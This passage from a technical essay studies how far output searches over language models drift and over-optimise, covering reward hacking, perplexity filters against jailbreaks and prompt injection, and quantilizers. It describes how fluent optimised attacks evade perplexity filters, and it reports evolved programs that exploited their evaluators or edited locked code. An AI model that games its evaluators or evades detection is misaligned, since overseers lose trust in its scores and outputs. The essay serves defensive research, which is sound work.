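Measuring states still doesn't separate good novelty from bad. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true score above both a safe starting policy and a hacking one. They tested 16 combinations of four grid games, two kinds of policy and two divergences. In 9 of them, no weight worked for any of ten random seeds. The policy trained on the true score, like the hacking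 one, had moved far from the safe policy, so a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement.

### Who draws the groups

The obvious objection is that the result depends on how the outputs are grouped. Search B in the earlier table has a divergence of 0.80 nats when the groups are built-in sort, buggy loop and empty list. With two groups instead, functions that pass the flawed test and functions that fail it, the divergence is zero because the base model and search B both pass 71% of the time, and the measurement no longer shows the exploit.

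Real judging prompts differ in what they count as a different solution. Under the prompt in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), two solutions that share a general approach are different if their crucial intermediate steps differ. Under the prompt in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), the core method must differ, and the judge must ignore "minor bugs in the same method". A judge following the second prompt could easily treat `return []` as a minor bug. Groups can also be too fine. Farquhar and colleagues' method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched, and wrongly flagged the model as unsure.

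The data-processing inequality gives a partial answer. The divergence measured after grouping outputs is never larger than the divergence between the outputs themselves, so a bad grouping can understate drift but can't overstate it, apart from sampling error and inconsistent labelling. An engineer can therefore try several groupings and take the largest result, but has to choose them before seeing the search's outputs, for the same reason that the comparison distribution in a likelihood-ratio test has to be fixed in advance.

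A new kind of failure may fit none of the groups, so the engineer can add one called "other". Its probability is informative even if nobody understands the programs in it. If the group contains 0.1% of the base model's programs and 30% of the programs from the search, the divergence is at least 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.001) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.999) = 1.5 nats. This only works if the judge recognises that a program is new. A program that looks like an ordinary merge sort but behaves differently on lists longer than those in the tests would probably be grouped with the merge sorts.

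If the base model never uses a strategy, its outputs also provide no evidence about how well the score works for that strategy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) makes this point about Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. A correlation measured on the base policy's behaviour does not limit how bad the true score can be in states that the policy never visits.

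The grouping also becomes unreliable once a system optimises for it. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model during training for using approaches that a judge classed as different. The number of approaches fell by 18% according to that judge, but by 38% according to a second judge that played no part in the training. The second judge's count was lower than after ordinary reinforcement learning. An evolutionary search that uses a judge to keep its population varied would therefore need a different judge to measure its drift.

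## Whether likelihood detects optimised text: the evidence from perplexity filters

A measure of strategy becomes unreliable when a system optimises for it, and the same could be true of likelihood. Security researchers have tested this since 2023, because screening chatbot prompts by perplexity takes little compute. They want to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

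Some jailbreaks use an automatic search to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. This search is sequential because earlier scores guide later attempts, but it is over prompts instead of outputs. Perplexity filters, which reject prompts that are too improbable under a language model, are the most thoroughly studied use of likelihood to detect optimised text.

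### How a perplexity filter works

The simplest filter rejects a prompt if its perplexity, which rises with the average surprisal of its tokens, is above a threshold.

A short improbable string can have little effect on the perplexity of a long prompt. Suppose an email has 380 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish at 9 nats. The whole text averages 3.3 nats, a perplexity of 27, compared with 20 for the ordinary part alone. A windowed filter splits the text into short chunks and uses the highest chunk average. With 10-token chunks, that is 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100.

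A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more honest prompts. To compare filters without picking a threshold, researchers use the AUC, which is the chance that a random attack has a higher perplexity than a random honest prompt. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that the filter does no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the attacks tend to be more predictable than the honest prompts.

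### Gibberish and false alarms

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter with five small open models. Each attack was a harmful request followed by an optimised 20-token string. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests alone, so that only the strings would trigger the filter. At most 1% of attacks passed the whole-text filter, and none passed the windowed one.

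On average, the whole-text filter also rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter rejected 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. If 4% of all prompts were attacks and the windowed filter caught every one, about two-thirds of its alarms would still be false. Jain and colleagues considered this too many false alarms for a filter that simply drops prompts, but thought the filter could help decide which prompts need further checks.

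Unusual but harmless text causes many of the false alarms. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) compares the GPT-2 perplexity of 1,407 machine-made attacks with that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with foreign words, mathematics, code or spelling mistakes.

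Perplexity is erratic for short texts because it averages over few tokens. If each token's surprisal varies independently with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the average over five tokens has a standard deviation of 1.1 nats, and an increase of that size triples the perplexity. Over 100 tokens, the standard deviation is only 0.25 nats. The attacks were fairly long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test data. It missed all 23 human-written attacks, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary prompts.

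NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter that the company distributes, reports a false alarm rate of 0.04%. The filter measures perplexity at the beginning and end of prompts longer than 20 words and rejects any prompt that scores above 1,845.65. It catches 49 of 50 optimised attacks, but the threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so this isn't an independent test. The documentation warns of significantly more false alarms on code and non-English text.

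The same software has a second rule for the opposite case, long text that is very predictable. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and rejects high values. At the default setting, this rule caught 31% of a broader collection of jailbreaks and rejected 7.4% of honest prompts.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why perplexity filters do well on gibberish. For text of a given length, a perplexity threshold is the best possible test of whether the text came from the language model or from tokens drawn uniformly at random, because it is a likelihood-ratio test between those two distributions. Optimised strings aren't random, but in an experiment in the paper, perplexity almost perfectly separated strings optimised without regard to fluency from real users' queries. The theoretical result doesn't cover text from other sources, such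 as fluent text that a search selected for its score.

### A yardstick made from pairs of tokens

Different language models give the same text different perplexities, so a threshold of 1,000 isn't equally strict for all of them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) instead measures all perplexities with the same, much simpler model. This bigram model predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of text. If `sorted` follows 2% of the appearances of `return`, for example, its probability after `return` is 0.02.

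The filter's threshold lets 99.9% of normal text through, and the same threshold applies to attacks on any chatbot. Researchers can also look up which pairs of tokens made a string improbable. However, the filter had high false alarm rates for text in Finnish, Hungarian and German.

Scoring outputs with the same bigram model would also help to compare searches that use different base models, but it would not measure drift, which is relative to a particular base model and prompt. A bigram model ignores both. For example, it could rate `return []` as likely because the sequence is common in Python, even if the prompt asks for a function that sorts a list.

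### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Jain and colleagues found that 2023 search methods could not easily produce strings that were both fluent and effective, but text optimised for both fluency and its intended effect can now pass perplexity filters.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied malicious instructions hidden in emails that Gemini models read for a user. A perplexity filter caught 68% to 90% of the gibberish instructions and wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless emails. It did poorly on readable instructions.

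The gibberish in that experiment came from a beam search. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), another attack based on beam search raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 prompts, about what we would expect if it had no effect on perplexity. We therefore can't predict whether a filter will detect the result from the use of beam search alone. We also need to know whether anything in the search favoured fluent text.

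*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares its detector with a perplexity baseline. The baseline worked moderately well on fluent optimised prompts but was close to chance on a set of hand-written ones. On attacks that disguise a request with a cipher, its AUC was 0.007 with one model and 0.027 with another, so nearly all the attacks were more predictable than the benign prompts. A filter that rejected low-perplexity prompts would have caught most of these attacks, which supports testing for text that is too predictable as well as text that is too surprising.

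The most demanding test is in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026), which compares 1,012 optimised attacks, most of them from methods designed to produce fluent text, with 1,012 benign prompts chosen to have a similar spread of perplexities. Because of this matching, whole-text perplexity was bound to fail. Windowed perplexity still did fairly well, because the optimised part of a prompt can be improbable even when the prompt's average perplexity is ordinary.

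Their own detector keeps a running sum. For each token, Z measures how far the model's uncertainty about the next token is above its usual level, in units of the usual spread. The sum is updated by

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

and the detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. In ordinary text, the ups and downs keep bringing W back towards zero. If 40 tokens in a row are each 0.5 units above normal, W rises by 20, although no single token looks unusual.

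| Attacks | Detector | AUC across models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, optimised | Whole-text perplexity | 0.70–0.82 | Chen and colleagues |
| Hand-written | Whole-text perplexity | 0.49–0.53 | Chen and colleagues |
| Optimised, with matched honest prompts | Whole-text perplexity | 0.46–0.51 | Alshaalan and Rodrigues |
| Same | Best windowed perplexity | 0.77–0.91 | Alshaalan and Rodrigues |
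| Same | Running sum of uncertainty | 0.82–0.91 | Alshaalan and Rodrigues |

A running sum of surprisal did even better on one model, Llama-2-7B, with an AUC of 0.92. So adding up small deviations seems to matter more than the choice between surprisal and uncertainty.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that the standard perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak prompts. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes perplexity filters as an early method, followed by detectors of harmful meaning and by language models that reason about a prompt's purpose.

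### From optimised prompts to searched outputs

Perplexity filters work best against searches over arbitrary token strings. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so a search that ignores likelihood usually returns gibberish. For example, Kwa and colleagues optimised against a reward model and found a 133-token sequence whose perplexity under Llama 2-chat was about 24,000.

In best-of-n, and in beam and tree searches that sample from the base model, the candidates are already fluent, so likelihood affects the search even though the score doesn't include it. The earlier blockwise search, with 16 candidates for each of eight 32-token blocks, has a KL divergence from the base model of at most 14.7 nats, or 0.057 nats per token. If the search doesn't increase the entropy of the outputs, the average surprisal per token can rise by at most that much, which would raise the perplexity by about 6%.

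If surprisal has the same standard deviation of 2.5 nats per token, its average over an ordinary 256-token output has a standard deviation of about 0.16 nats, so a rise of 0.057 nats would give a whole-text filter an AUC of only about 0.6.

The 6% limit no longer applies if the score favours surprising text, because selecting for such text also increases the entropy of the outputs. If the surprisals of ordinary outputs are normally distributed, 14.7 nats of divergence could raise the average surprisal by up to √(2 × 14.7) ≈ 5.4 standard deviations, which any filter would detect. Whether likelihood detects this kind of search therefore depends heavily on how the score is related to surprisal.

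No detector can do better than chance at telling a best-of-n winner from a base model output with the same score. Best-of-n selects only by score, so its winners with a given score have the same distribution as the base model's outputs with that score. This limit doesn't apply to sequential search, because its early choices can favour some high-scoring outputs over others with the same score.

Drift is harder to detect in evolutionary search, because the programs may look ordinary given the later prompts that produced them. A filter would probably miss the drift unless it measured each program's likelihood given the original prompt.

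The evidence from prompts supports the conclusion that ordinary perplexity in an output does not indicate that little optimisation took place. It also suggests checking short windows and running sums, because an average can hide a strange passage. But there are reasons to expect detection rates for outputs to differ from those for prompts.

Likelihood might work better on outputs than it did on prompts. A chatbot's filter must handle any subject and any language, but an engineer can draw thousands of ordinary outputs for the same prompt and set the threshold from those. This should remove many of the false alarms caused by code or foreign words.

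Many optimised prompts have a boundary where the ordinary-looking request ends and the added string begins. Windowed filters and running sums can detect the change in likelihood there. A program that the base model wrote in full may have no such boundary, although an evolved program with a few odd edits might.

The two tasks also have different targets. A filter is meant to separate attacks from benign prompts, but a searched output can be both optimised and good. Even a filter that recognised every searched output would flag exploits and better algorithms in the same way.

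*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the closest published test on outputs, which used answers optimised to score well with an AI judge. Human readers flagged 14% of these answers as manipulated, compared with 12% of ordinary answers.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a similar test for beam, tree or evolutionary search. It could use programming tasks with flawed visible tests and much more careful hidden ones:

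1. For each task, the base model writes several thousand ordinary programs.
2. Each search runs from the same prompt at several strengths, using the visible tests as its score.
3. The hidden tests, along with some human review, divide the winning programs into genuine solutions and exploits.
4. Researchers calculate the whole-text, windowed and running-sum surprisal of every program under the original prompt, and set each threshold so that it flags 1% of the ordinary programs.

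One comparison would test whether likelihood can detect the search itself, using searched and ordinary programs of similar length and, where the base model can reach it, the same visible score. The other would test whether likelihood can detect bad results, using exploits and genuine solutions with the same visible score. About 100 exploits would be enough to estimate their detection rate to within 10 percentage points.

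If the first comparison gave a high AUC and the second stayed near 0.5, surprisal could be used to compare how far searches drift but not to detect exploits. The experiment should also include a search over arbitrary token strings, because if the filters missed even those, the set-up would probably be at fault.

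## Whether equal drift means equal over-optimisation across search methods

An engineer with a good estimate of how far a search has drifted still needs to know whether that much drift makes outputs worse. Suppose best-of-n starts returning worse outputs at a KL divergence of about 6 nats on some task. If equal KL divergence means equal over-optimisation, beam search on the same task should also start getting worse at about 6 nats. Otherwise, each search method needs its own limit, and best-of-n results are little help in setting limits for the others.

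Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning can over-optimise by different amounts at the same KL divergence. But reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so KL divergence could still be used to compare search methods that don't.

### Choosing by the final score alone

Some search methods choose among complete outputs using only the proxy score. Examples are best-of-n, drawing outputs until one reaches a threshold score, and sampling each output with probability proportional to its base probability times e^(score/β). At any given proxy score, all three return the same mix of good outputs and exploits as the base model, so they differ only in how often they return outputs with each score.

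In an earlier example, the proxy score was an output's rank, and the gold score was the same except that the top 1% of outputs were exploits worth 0. The table compares all three methods at a drift of 3.62 nats, which is that of best-of-100.

| Method | Proxy score | Gold score | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 0.36 | 63% |
| Base probability × e^(score/β), β = 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.36 | 64% |
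| Draw until an output is in the top 2.7% | 0.987 | 0.62 | 37% |

At equal divergence, best-of-100 and the e^(score/β) distribution are almost indistinguishable. Threshold sampling returns far fewer exploits because it makes every output that passes the threshold 37 times as probable, while best-of-100 favours the highest-scoring outputs. So equal divergence doesn't guarantee equal over-optimisation, even without sequential search.

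Another difference is that sequential search often rates unfinished outputs. If two solutions have the same final score, the search will favour the one whose beginning was rated higher.

### A comparison at equal KL divergence

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) plots blockwise search and best-of-n on the same KL axis. The base model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. A separate "prefix scorer" rated the K candidates for each block by predicting the final reward.

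In the first task, the reward was the length of a reply in a Reddit conversation. Blockwise search with K = 6 matched best-of-50 on both length and KL divergence, using about an eighth as many samples. Mudgal and colleagues report savings of up to ten times. The formulas give 0.96 nats per block for K = 6 and 2.93 nats for best-of-50, so the two agree if a reply takes about three blocks. But length was both the proxy and the true score. Mudgal and colleagues chose it to avoid over-optimisation, so the match can't show that the two searches over-optimise equally.

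On the other tasks, a separate, much larger PaLM 2 model judged replies against the base model's. Blockwise search did worse than best-of-n at the same KL figure on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summaries. But it did about as well as best-of-n when the researchers used the helpfulness scorer, without retraining the scorer, with a different base model.

These comparisons changed the scorer as well as the search method. The prefix scorers agreed with human preferences on 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that ranked complete replies. Scorer quality mattered, because blockwise search did much worse in the length task when the prefix scorer was noisier.

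One result gives some support to using divergence as a common scale across methods. The researchers started from a model that preference training had already moved 2.5 nats from the original, then added a blockwise search with K = 8, for another 2.5 nats. This did about as well as blockwise search alone with K = 32, at 5 nats. However, the two divergences don't strictly add, because the total is above 5 nats if the search favours outputs that training had already made more common.

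All of these comparisons focused on KL values below 10 nats, because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting above that. They provide little evidence about whether the two searches would start to overfit at the same KL value.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Most other studies give the searches equal compute, which can allow very different amounts of drift. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a tree search with 128 partial answers in each of four layers. After each of the first three layers, the search kept the best 32, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote four continuations of each. By the counting argument used earlier for beam search, the search can make an output up to 128 × 4³ = 8,192 times as probable as it is under the base model. The KL divergence is therefore at most 9.0 nats, compared with 3.9 for best-of-128, which uses the same number of tokens.

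GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of ordinary best-of-128. The table gives win rates on 100 general instructions, with standard errors of about 3 percentage points. The "implicit" ratings measure how much more probable the text is under a preference-trained model than under the same model before that training. The weighted version counts later tokens less.

| Search and rating | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
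|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, weighted implicit | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |
| Tree search, ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Best-of-128, weighted implicit | 58.5% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| Best-of-128, unweighted implicit | 64.9% | 51.3% | 43.1% | 39.3% |

The tree search could drift more than twice as far as best-of-128, but it gained almost nothing when the ordinary reward model rated the partial answers. Best-of-128 drifts at most 3.9 nats from the base model whatever score it uses, yet its win rate with the unweighted rating ranged from 39% to 65%. In these tests, the choice of score affected the results at least as much as how far the method could drift.

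Reward models trained on complete answers are often poor at rating unfinished ones. Qiu and colleagues found barely any correlation between the reward for the first third of an answer and the reward for the whole. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports a positive correlation for a process reward model, which learns to rate individual steps. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) had already found that tree search produced less fluent text and met its goal less often when a reward model replaced a value model trained on partial text.

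*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* gives the clearest example of beam search getting worse where best-of-n doesn't. It tested both on 500 competition mathematics questions, with budgets of up to 256 answers and correctness as the true score. Beam search was well ahead of best-of-n at small budgets but often fell behind it at large ones. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, beam search's accuracy fell as the budget grew, while best-of-n's did not. On the next two levels, beam search stayed ahead. Neither method made much progress on the hardest questions.

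Some of beam search's solutions ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others had only one or two steps. A version that looked several steps ahead before rating each candidate generally did worst at a given budget. The paper attributes the poor results to the search exploiting the process reward model.

Beam search's over-optimisation could still be consistent with KL divergence as a common scale. If a solution has ten steps and the search keeps a quarter of its 256 candidates each time, the density ratio can reach 256 × 4⁹. That allows up to 18.0 nats of divergence, while best-of-256 is limited to 4.5. Beam search may have over-optimised only because it drifted further, but we can't tell without an estimate of its actual divergence.

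Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that beam search compared worst with plain sampling on hard problems. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and counted a problem as solved if any returned solution was correct. When each method returned one solution, beam search guided by a process reward model solved over 20 percentage points more school mathematics problems than plain sampling. When each returned 32, beam search solved about 5 points fewer school problems and nearly 30 points fewer competition problems.

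The difference in scoring may explain why the two studies disagree about difficulty. Counting a problem as solved if any returned solution is correct rewards variety, and a hard problem has few promising beginnings, so losing any of them matters more. In searches guided by a model that predicts final success, the search had discarded a workable beginning at some step in between 77% and 89% of failures. Such a loss of variety isn't over-optimisation in the sense used here. But Yu and colleagues also added selection pressure by increasing the number of candidates while still returning eight solutions, and the results did not improve and sometimes got worse.

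Other search methods also work best at a particular size. In *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025), tree search did best with five branches per node and a depth of three or five, and wider trees did worse. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that widening the beam left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, even for recent reasoning models.

### A search with a fixed target

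If drift causes over-optimisation, a search whose drift stops growing should be able to use more compute safely. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, built one, called QAlign. It starts with an ordinary answer and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a random position in the current answer.
2. The base model rewrites everything from that position on.
3. QAlign accepts the new answer with probability min(1, e^((new score − old score)/β) × old length / new length).

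A long enough chain produces samples from the e^(score/β) distribution described above. If the base model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that distribution's divergence from the base model is σ²/(2β²), however long the chain runs. When β is half of σ, the divergence is 2 nats, about the same as for best-of-19.

In a test on school mathematics problems, best-of-n was briefly ahead of QAlign, but its error rate then started to rise with more compute while QAlign's continued to fall. With a general-purpose reward model and 1,024 answers per question, QAlign averaged 67.1% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 53.5% for best-of-n.

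That comparison favours QAlign because QAlign votes over the answers in its chain, while best-of-n returns only one sample. A vote over ordinary samples scored 62.3% with no reward model and 59.2% when the reward model weighted the votes. QAlign beat both, but voting accounts for much of its lead over best-of-n.

The experiment also matched the methods on compute rather than divergence. Faria and Smith derive an approximation that would allow a fairer test. Under strong assumptions, best-of-n behaves like QAlign's target with β roughly equal to σ/√(2 ln n). Researchers could set β to match a chosen n and take a single answer from QAlign's chain instead of voting. Both methods would then depend only on the final score, so their over-optimisation should be nearly the same, as in the table of three methods above.

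### Evolved programs that exploited their evaluators

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many exploits in evolutionary search. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), evolved programs selected which stored tokens a language model kept within a memory budget. The evaluator didn't check that the number of kept tokens matched the budget, and one program exploited this. Another run produced a program that changed code it was supposed to leave alone.

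The default prompt in that system is a request for improvements, with no mention of which code is locked. Editing the locked code may therefore be a fairly ordinary response to the prompt, with low surprisal.

An AlphaEvolve user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. Exploits remained common even after an AI agent checked each experiment for known loopholes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve designed classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The evolved programs improved less on test data than on their search scores, so the proxy–gold gap grew.

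Evolutionary search can also spread an exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. If the top output in a best-of-n batch is an exploit, an engineer who notices can often use the runner-up instead, but in an evolved population the runners-up may descend from the exploit. In the paper's system, a second agent inspects every program that passes evaluation, and suspected exploits cannot become parents.

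Without a published KL estimate for a complete evolutionary run, we can't say whether these exploits appeared at more or less drift than they would under best-of-n.

Another problem is that the evolved program may itself be a search. Georgiev and colleagues mainly used AlphaEvolve to write programs that search for a good mathematical construction within a time limit, and scored each program by the best construction it found. A short, ordinary program that tries random changes could test millions of constructions, yet its text might have a surprisal of only a few dozen nats. That figure wouldn't include any of the optimisation the program does when it runs.

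### Why the same drift could do different harm

Sequential search scores candidates more often than best-of-n does. When each method generates 4,096 tokens, best-of-16 rates 16 complete outputs, while a search with 16 candidates for each of eight blocks makes 128 ratings. Each choice tends to favour candidates that the scorer has overrated.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculate the size of this effect. Suppose one of n candidates is correct, its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and every rating has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest rating among the wrong candidates is then inflated by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives a supposed limit on the number of candidates, beyond which they expect search to reduce performance:

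n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

But search can still help beyond this limit, which marks the point where the highest-rated wrong candidate is expected to overtake the correct one. With Δ = σ, the formula gives a limit of 2.6 candidates. In a pool of 16, the correct candidate would still be chosen 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. Under these assumptions, which again describe regressional Goodhart, larger pools never reduce accuracy if each candidate has a fixed chance of being correct.

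Their experiments are more informative. Three models with about 7 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions using beam search with up to 16 candidates per step. The search and its limit on drift were the same for both scorers tested. With a process reward model as the scorer, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. With the model's own perplexity as the scorer, accuracy barely changed for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. These drops suggest that perplexity systematically favoured some wrong steps, since evenly spread noise wouldn't cause them.

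Errors in step-by-step ratings can also accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the aim is to avoid c. The search chooses each letter with probability proportional to its base probability times the scorer's rating, and the scorer slightly overrates any text that ends in a.

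If the scorer overrates these texts by 10%, a 400-letter string has about 210 a's on average instead of 200, a shift of about one standard deviation. At 10,000 letters, the shift is almost five standard deviations. The error barely changes the KL divergence, which at 400 letters is 162.6 nats instead of 162.2. The extra a's are harmless in this example, but if each one stood for a needless step in a solution, the outputs would be worse than those of an unbiased search with almost the same divergence.

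Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a search can avoid this accumulation, for a broad class of rating errors, by sometimes deleting its latest step. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an advantage for beam search over best-of-n. The beam search in that paper rates partial answers using token probabilities estimated from sampled continuations, and uses the external reward model only on complete answers.

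Another possible explanation is that the KL figures for sequential search are too high. Mudgal and colleagues used upper bounds for both best-of-n and blockwise search. If the blockwise bound was looser, it overstated drift by more, which would make blockwise search look worse than best-of-n at the same reported KL.

The bound's overestimate of KL probably doesn't explain much of the shortfall with 32-token blocks, the largest that Mudgal and colleagues tried. Even if the base model always gave its top token a probability of 0.9, the bound for three blocks with K = 6 would be at most about 0.2 nats too high, provided that different blocks never tie. With four-token blocks, however, two draws would be identical more than 40% of the time, so the bound could be far too high. This may account for some of their finding that smaller blocks generally did worse at a given KL figure.

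### An experiment that would settle it

The programming tasks proposed in the previous section, with flawed visible tests and careful hidden ones, would suit this question too. The base model should have open weights so that researchers can calculate token probabilities. The proxy score would be the share of visible tests a program passes, and the gold score would be the share of hidden tests it passes. Adding a small bonus for speed to both scores would break most ties.

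Researchers would run best-of-n, threshold sampling, a QAlign chain, blockwise search, beam search, tree search and evolutionary search on the same 500 tasks, each at several strengths. Every method would return one program, with no voting. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for comparing methods by tokens, so the researchers would record the number of tokens for every run, as well as the number of ratings.

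Blockwise and beam search would each run in two versions. In one, a trained scorer would rate partial programs. In the other, the base model would complete each partial program several times, and the rating would be the completions' average score on the visible tests. Comparing the two versions would show how much harm comes from the trained scorer's errors.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
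| KL divergence | Blockwise: apply the best-of-n estimator to each block. Evolutionary: report upper and lower bounds. |
| Surprisal | Run the base model once on the original prompt and the returned program. |
| Equivalent sample count | Draw 10,000 ordinary programs per task and count those that score at least as high. Report a lower bound if there are none. |
| Proxy–gold gap | Subtract the hidden-test score from the visible-test score. |
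| Novelty of strategy | Fix the groups in advance, then compare how often the base model and the search use each one. |

KL divergence and novelty describe a distribution, so measuring them requires repeated runs on the same task. Researchers could do a few hundred runs on each of about 20 tasks and a single run on each of the rest.

For each measure, researchers would use the best-of-n results to fit a curve relating its value to the gold score, then use that curve to predict the gold scores of the other searches. If a measure is a common scale, its predictions should be accurate for all of them. The gap already contains the gold score, so they would measure it on half of the tasks and use it to predict results on the other half. With 500 tasks, the standard error of an average gold score is at most 2.2 percentage points, so a 10-point difference between two searches would be clear.

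If the search methods over-optimised equally at equal KL divergence only when partial outputs were rated from their completions, the trained scorer would be the likely cause of the differences. If they still differed, and no other measure of drift made them match, engineers would have to find a separate stopping point for each method.

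## Whether a small divergence rules out an extreme outcome

A limit on drift could still work as a safety limit even if every search method needs its own stopping point. An engineer might accept slightly worse outputs as long as disasters, such as a program that wipes a disk, stay almost as rare as they are under the base model. A limit on the density ratio guarantees this, but a limit on KL divergence usually doesn't unless it is so tight that the search has almost no effect.

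### Guarantees from the density ratio

Best-of-n can't make any outcome more than n times as probable as it is under the base model, as proved in an earlier section. If the base model writes a disk-wiping program once in a billion attempts, best-of-100 returns one at most once in 10 million runs. This bound holds even if the score favours disk-wiping programs, and the engineer can use it without knowing in advance what the disaster would look like.

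The same limit applies to average harm. With P for the base model, Q for the search and c(y) for the harm that output y does, which is never negative,

average harm of the search = Σ Q(y) × c(y) ≤ Σ n × P(y) × c(y) = n × average harm of the base model

If the base model's outputs cause $1 of damage on average, best-of-100 outputs cause at most $100 on average, whether the damage comes from many small bugs or one rare catastrophe.

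Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built this inequality into a design for AI agents called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a way to stop agents from pursuing their goals by bizarre means. A quantilizer takes a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a person might do, ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few percent. If it picks from the top 10%, the average harm is at most 10 times that of following the trusted distribution, and the limit rises to 100 times for the top 1%. For text, using a quantilizer is the same as drawing outputs until one scores above a threshold.

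Taylor also proved that no other method has a better worst-case guarantee, and Carey (2019) restates the theorem in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* To see why, suppose we know only that the base model's average harm is k. In the worst case, all of that harm comes from the output whose probability the search has raised the most. If that output's density ratio is R, the search's average harm is R × k. The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest density ratio, and among all searches whose largest ratio is R, a quantilizer has the highest average score.

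The guarantee fails if outputs can be far better, as well as far worse, than their proxy scores indicate. The base model's average may then look fine because rare, very good outputs offset rare, very bad ones, and a quantilizer could pick only the very bad ones. Carey proves that if the hidden part of the true score is unbounded both above and below, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

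Carey also trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simple games with misleading scores. Agents trained to maximise the misleading score exploited it in all three games and got worse true scores than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse than it in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one to meet the theorem's conditions.

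MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on the trusted distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee because the probability ratios from each step multiply. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of nine steps can make a particular sequence of actions a billion times as probable as it is under the trusted distribution.

An engineer usually has to estimate how rare the disaster is under the base model. If 30,000 outputs sampled from the base model include no disaster, its base probability is below 0.01% with 95% confidence, so the risk under best-of-100 is below 1%. Establishing the same 1% limit for best-of-60,000 would require 18 million base-model outputs with no disaster.

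### What a KL limit guarantees

To find out what KL divergence guarantees, we can sort the outputs into two groups, the bad outcome and everything else. Let p be the probability of the bad outcome under the base model and q its probability under the search. Grouping outputs never increases KL divergence, so

KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The right-hand side equals q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)), minus the entropy of a two-way split with probabilities q and 1 − q. The term with ln(1/(1 − p)) can't be negative, and the entropy is at most ln 2. This gives

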